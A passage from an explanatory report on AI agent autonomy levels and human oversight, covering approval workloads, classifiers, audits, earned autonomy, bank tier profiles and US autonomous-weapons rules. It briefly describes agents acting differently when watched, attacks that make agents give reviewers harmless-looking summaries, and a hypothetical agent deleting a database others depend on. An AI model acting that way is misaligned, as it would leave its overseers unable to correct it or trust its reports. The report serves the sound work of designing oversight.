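| 3 | It narrows the list to a few |
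| 4 | It recommends a restart |
| 5 | It restarts the application if she approves |
| 6 | It restarts the application unless she vetoes this within a set time |
| 7 | It restarts the application and then tells her |
| 8 | It restarts the application and tells her only if she asks |
| 9 | It restarts the application and tells her only if it decides to |
| 10 | It decides and acts without regard to her |

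Microsoft's Review mode corresponds to level 5 and its Autonomous mode to level 7. The computer has the same freedom to act at levels 7 to 9. These levels differ only in what the engineer learns afterwards, which matters because she can't undo a mistake she doesn't know about.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued that a single automation level is too crude a description of a system that does several jobs. They rated four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In Review mode, the server agent gathers and analyses information almost entirely by itself but needs approval for the action it chooses. The three researchers proposed judging each level of automation first by its effect on people, including their workload, attention and skills, and then by the system's reliability and how serious its errors would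 be.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead rank agents by the role left to the user:

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and do the work together |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
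| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and turns to the user when it is stuck or a step is risky |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone while the user can watch and stop it |

"Operator" here means the person doing the task, not the company that runs the system. An approver is already at the second-highest level of autonomy, because she no longer helps make the plan. A consultant might have told the agent at the start that finance uses orders-copy, but an approver has to remember this when the request to delete it appears.

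### Autonomy, capability and harm

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. The same model can work at level 1 or level 5, depending on how the company sets up the harness. For example, a very capable model in a chat window may have no power to act, and a simple thermostat runs for years without approval.

The harm an action can do depends mostly on what the system has access to. Hsu and colleagues point out that, judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. They sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard the actions are to reverse. Drafting a memo is fully reversible, contacting a customer is hard to reverse, and releasing a payment is irreversible. The last two classes, changing access or infrastructure and creating further agents,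 can also expand what the system can do next.

These classes need some adjustment in practice. Reading has no side effects, but an agent that reads medical records can do more harm than one that reads weather reports, so Hsu and colleagues record the sensitivity of the data separately. Several agents can also work together to carry out an action that none could alone. One might fetch a customer's bank details, another prepare a payment and a third submit it. A company that rated each agent separately could miss that together they can move money.

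### How many reviewers approval takes

Suppose the shop's 20 server agents each make 30 consequential requests an hour. At two minutes per review, reviewing each hour's 600 requests takes 1,200 minutes, so 20 reviewers would have to work without a pause. If they spent 80% of their time on reviews, the shop would need 25 on duty at any time. Covering all 168 hours of the week would take 105 people on 40-hour contracts, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

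If only 5% of requests needed review, the work would fall to 30 requests an hour, enough to occupy one reviewer full-time. One person still wouldn't be enough, because requests arrive unevenly and any backlog would tend to grow. With two people sharing the queue, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 40 seconds.

The number of harmful requests that get through depends on the quality of the check as well as the staffing. Suppose 0.1% of the 600 requests are harmful, or 0.6 an hour:

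| Check on every request | Share of harmful requests caught | Harmful requests let through per hour | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.60 | 14.4 |
| A person | 13.6% | 0.52 | 12.4 |
| An automatic classifier | 89% | 0.07 | 1.6 |

At the person's rate, the shop would employ 105 people to stop two harmful requests a day. Both catch rates come from one Anthropic experiment that used paid testers and clearly dangerous commands, so the table illustrates the problem but doesn't predict what would happen at a real company.

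If, as a compromise, a person decides on the requests that the classifier flags, most of the classifier's benefit can be lost. The testers in the experiment approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If the shop's reviewers released the same share, about 0.46 flagged harmful requests would go ahead each hour. Adding the 0.07 that the classifier missed gives a total of about 0.52, the same as with no classifier.

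Real reviewers should do better than the testers, who saw no warning that anything had been flagged. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the catch rate with the most informative prompt was 76%. If reviewers caught the same share of flagged harmful requests, about 0.2 an hour would get through. That is still more than if nobody could overrule the classifier, although strict blocking would also stop legitimate work. A company that lets people release blocked requests needs to know how often they release harmful ones.

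### Ways to reduce the number of approvals

At an international exchange on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026, scientists, companies and officials from 13 countries concluded that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. They recommended a mix of approval points, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted review, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. All of these methods save time but make it more likely that a mistake will be missed.

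#### Tiers by action and environment

Podala Narasimha sets the amount of oversight by what the agent wants to do and where:

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe: read data | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose: suggest an edit or do a dry run | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the edit before it takes effect |
| Act: change something directly | Automatic | Someone is notified | Needs approval |
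| Destroy: delete something | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

Tiers miss harm from actions in any cell of the table that nobody reviews. If the agent had renamed orders-copy instead of deleting it, the request would have counted as an ordinary change in staging. Someone would have received a notice, but the finance reports would still have stopped working. The label "staging" described the engineers' use of the database but didn't show who else depended on it.

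In its governance framework for agentic AI, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to define points that require human approval. It gives four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. A company can list high-stakes decisions and irreversible actions in advance. To detect unusual behaviour, someone has to measure what is normal, so that the first time a system tries to rename a database, the request goes to a person even in a staging environment.

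Moving work to the "propose" tier improves the review, but people still have to do it. Each week, the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 code changes written by agents and reviewed by humans, according to Hsu and colleagues. If each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 217 hours a week, or the full-time work of about five people.

#### Approval of plans

The engineer could instead approve a plan and let the agent carry it out. If each plan covers 30 requests, the shop's 600 hourly requests become 20 plans. Even at ten minutes per plan, each hour of requests would take a little over three reviewer-hours instead of 20. A plan also shows how the steps fit together, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands.

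A reviewer approves an agent's plan before the agent has found out what the task involves. A plan to "delete old log files" might sound sensible until the agent reaches a folder of payment logs that the company must keep for seven years. Deleting those logs would match the plan, so a check that compares actions with the plan would allow it.

A company can reduce this risk by specifying limits as well as intended steps. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose that developers declare an application's agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints, together with an "envelope" of permitted behaviour. The agents can then choose their own steps, and even rearrange the application where permitted, while separate software enforces the limits. At a checkpoint, work pauses until a person gives permission or information. For the log files, an envelope could forbid deleting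 anything in the payments folder even if the plan included it, but it would protect only the folders that someone had thought to specify.

#### Batch review and random audits

In batch review, a person looks at many actions together, such as all of yesterday's restarts. She may notice that one application accounts for 40 of them, which no single request would have shown her. But if the actions have already run, she can only repair the damage. The company could hold them until she has read the batch, but a server that needs a restart now can't wait for the review. One bad item is also easy to overlook in a list of 200, especially if the screen has a button to approve them all.

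A random audit checks only a sample. The 20 agents make 14,400 requests a day, and reviewing 1% of them takes just under five hours. With 14.4 harmful requests a day, the sample will contain one about every seven days. If the auditor recognises half of the harmful requests she sees, she will find one about every two weeks, by which time the agents will have made about 200 harmful requests.

Audits are therefore nearly useless for stopping individual mistakes, but much better for estimating how common mistakes are. If a careful auditor finds nothing harmful in 3,000 randomly chosen requests, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate of harmful requests is below 0.1%. If she fails to recognize half of the harmful requests she reviews, the limit is 0.2%. The audit has to include requests that an automatic check approved, since no other review will reveal what that check misses.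 It can sample risky actions more heavily if the company corrects for this when calculating the rate.

#### Review by another AI system

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired and can check all 600 requests an hour, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent. As with the two-person check, the review adds little if both parties miss the same problems. Using models from different developers, or giving the reviewer information the agent didn't have, should make their errors less alike.

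AI can help human reviewers by summarising requests, but their decisions then depend on the summaries, which gives attackers another target. Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks that make an agent present a harmless-looking summary, or that tire reviewers with so many prompts that they stop reading.

AI developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and the Singapore participants warn that people may struggle to verify this oversight. Having people audit a sample of the AI reviewer's decisions would help, though the sample may have to be very large to catch rare failures.

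#### Autonomy earned by record

The Singapore participants also favour relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. The server agent might start by asking before every restart and later restart applications without asking if its record is good.

A longer record of harmless actions is stronger evidence that a system is safe. After n actions with none harmful, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful actions is roughly 3/n, so 1,000 harmless restarts show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, a company would need 300,000 harmless actions, which would take one agent nearly 14 months at 30 an hour. A company can use such a record to justify automatic restarts, but not the power to delete the customer database, because one mistake there could be disastrous.

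The calculation also assumes that someone knows which actions were harmless. A tired reviewer may have approved harmful actions, so 1,000 approvals don't show that 1,000 decisions were good. The calculation further assumes that future actions will resemble past ones. A good record with restarts doesn't carry over to payments, and an old model's record may not apply to a new one. An agent that recognised when people were watching could also behave better while its actions needed approval than afterwards. Before relaxing the approval rule, the company should decide what would make it restore the rule, and it should keep auditing afterwards.

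### Testing a claim about autonomy

A company's description of its agent may differ from how the agent works in practice. The profile that Hsu and colleagues propose for banks turns the description into a claim that someone can test. Its five tiers depend on what the agent does and on who takes over if it can't continue:

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the work | Nobody needs to |
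| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person |
| T2 | Carries out a task in several steps, with approval for every material action | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or at set warning signs | The person, after a handover |
| T4 | Acts without approval inside fixed limits that software enforces | The system, by going into a safe state |

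A T2 claim fails if reviewers approve by reflex, which habituation testing can reveal.

A T3 claim needs a test of the handover. Hsu and colleagues would measure whether the agent asks for help at the right moments, how quickly the person responds, how long they then take to gain competent control, and what happens during the delay. Suppose the server agent calls an engineer ten minutes before a server runs out of memory. She answers after two minutes but needs another 15 to understand the problem, so the handover fails even though the agent asked for help and she answered promptly.

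T4 has no such handover, so the bank has to show that the system can stop dangerous actions, limit damage, preserve important data and restore an earlier state. One example of a T4 system is software that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds under preset rules. Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-designed T4 system may be safer than a T3 system whose human backup is unreliable. This seems right when the system has a safe state to fall back on. Declining a doubtful payment is usually safe, though it could strand a traveller. However, a server agent may face an outage in which doing nothing and restarting are both harmful.

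The profile also states how strong its evidence is. At the lowest level the bank compiles its own documents, at the next it tests the agent, and at the highest an independent assessor tests it. The overall level is the lowest level of any part, so an independent test of the agent's permissions can't compensate for an untested claim about human approval. A new model, tool or permission can void the profile or require new tests, which prevents an agent from keeping the autonomy it was granted under a different configuration.

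### How users supervise agents in practice

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, reports data on how people supervise the company's agents. New users of Claude Code auto-approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The agent stopped to ask for input more often on complex tasks.

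This pattern suggests that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something seems wrong, rather than answering every prompt. That may be a better use of their attention, but the figures don't establish that it is safer. Someone may interrupt to correct a misunderstanding about the design and still overlook a dangerous command. New users who disliked working this way may also have left before they counted as experienced.

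A person can interrupt an agent only while watching it. A developer can watch one agent, but an engineer responsible for 20 cannot follow them all. For unattended work, an organization needs agents that stop on their own at the right moments, and it has to test whether they do.

### Directive 3000.09 and autonomous weapons

Armed forces face the same shortage of people. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a strike with a single remotely piloted drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people. At that rate, 1,000 drones in the air at once would need 3,000 to 6,000 people. They would need far fewer if software chose the targets and assigned the drones.

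The US rules for such weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and replaced with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. No update appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force.

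Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The appropriate level of judgment can vary with the weapon and the situation. A commander might exercise this judgment by deciding where and for how long a weapon may operate, and what kind of target it may attack.

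The other main requirements concern the weapon's design, testing and use:

- Developers must test it under realistic conditions, and test it again if its behaviour changes, for example through machine learning.
- It must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input.
- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before forces receive them. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised defences against attacks that come too fast for a person to respond, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent military need.
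- People who authorise or operate it must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, as Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports.

The approval thus applies to a type of weapon rather than to each shot. This resembles the FDA's advance approval of a range of changes and has the same weakness, because reviewers must foresee the conditions in which the weapon will be used. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon. The same outlet later reported that the revision added a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through and a working group to oversee the process.

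People still dispute what the directive should cover, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS wants the definition to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons, because people still tend to think of the drone or missile. This is a sensible reading of the existing test, because if a program chooses the target and a simple missile flies to it, reviewing only the missile would miss the program that chose the target.

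DiNapoli would replace talk of humans in, on or out of the loop with a standard of "meaningful human control", which would also cover what people do while developing a system and planning its use. The loop terms are hard to apply to an uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing, which a pilot in another aircraft is to direct by "calling plays", like a coach in American football. Some would call that pilot in the loop and others on it, and a former NATO secretary general has said that a human who gives only the initial order is out of the loop. A more useful question is whether the pilot understands what the uncrewed aircraft will do and can still stop it.

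### Should any system be fully autonomous?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli, 2025) argues that the risks to people grow as they hand over more control to AI agents. The paper defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits that people have set in advance. One of its examples is from 1980, when computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on the way to North America. People discovered the error by comparing the warning with other evidence.

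The example supports keeping people in decisions where an error would be catastrophic and they have independent evidence to check. It is much weaker evidence for requiring approval of a routine restart, where an engineer approves on a phone with only the agent's own account to go on. The paper's argument is also narrower than its title suggests. Card-payment software at T4 acts without approval but can't go beyond its preset rules, so it isn't fully autonomous by the paper's definition. A coding agent with every permission check switched off and no sandbox comes much closer to meeting that definition.

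Supporters of graduated autonomy would also keep some limits. Participants in the Singapore meeting want agents to gain independence step by step, with stricter controls for irreversible actions. Microsoft told the US government in 2026 that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, although it sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions. These supporters rely largely on the evidence about approval fatigue. If routine approvals catch few errors, a company loses little by removing them and can give the remaining decisions more time.

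The danger is that autonomy may only increase. An operator saves money each time it drops an approval requirement, while the added risk may not show for years. Each extension can also look small compared with the previous one, as with the medical alarm that could have lost two points of sensitivity at every update. Fixed limits that apply whatever the system's record would address part of Mitchell and colleagues' concern. So would giving the decision to extend autonomy to someone who doesn't profit from it.

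*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, consider overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. Under this approach, a bank would be responsible for an agent's payments whether or not an employee had approved them. The bank would then have a reason to choose the control that works best, and less opportunity to blame the employee.

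Accountability is a limited substitute for approval because it takes effect mainly after the harm. It works best when the bank bears the whole loss and can afford to pay, and less well when a family loses a house after a wrongly refused loan or a failure spreads to other banks. Supervisors also have to make clear what they expect. In April 2026, US federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on managing model risk, which Hsu and colleagues think created a gap.

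A bank that is fully accountable for its agents' payments still has to decide which ones they can make alone. It could let an agent refund small card charges automatically after a long clean record, while requiring a person to release every large transfer. The bank will never have a long enough record to trust an agent alone with an action that could bankrupt it. Such an action should have to pass a carefully tested approval gate or, if the agent doesn't need it, be unavailable to the agent.
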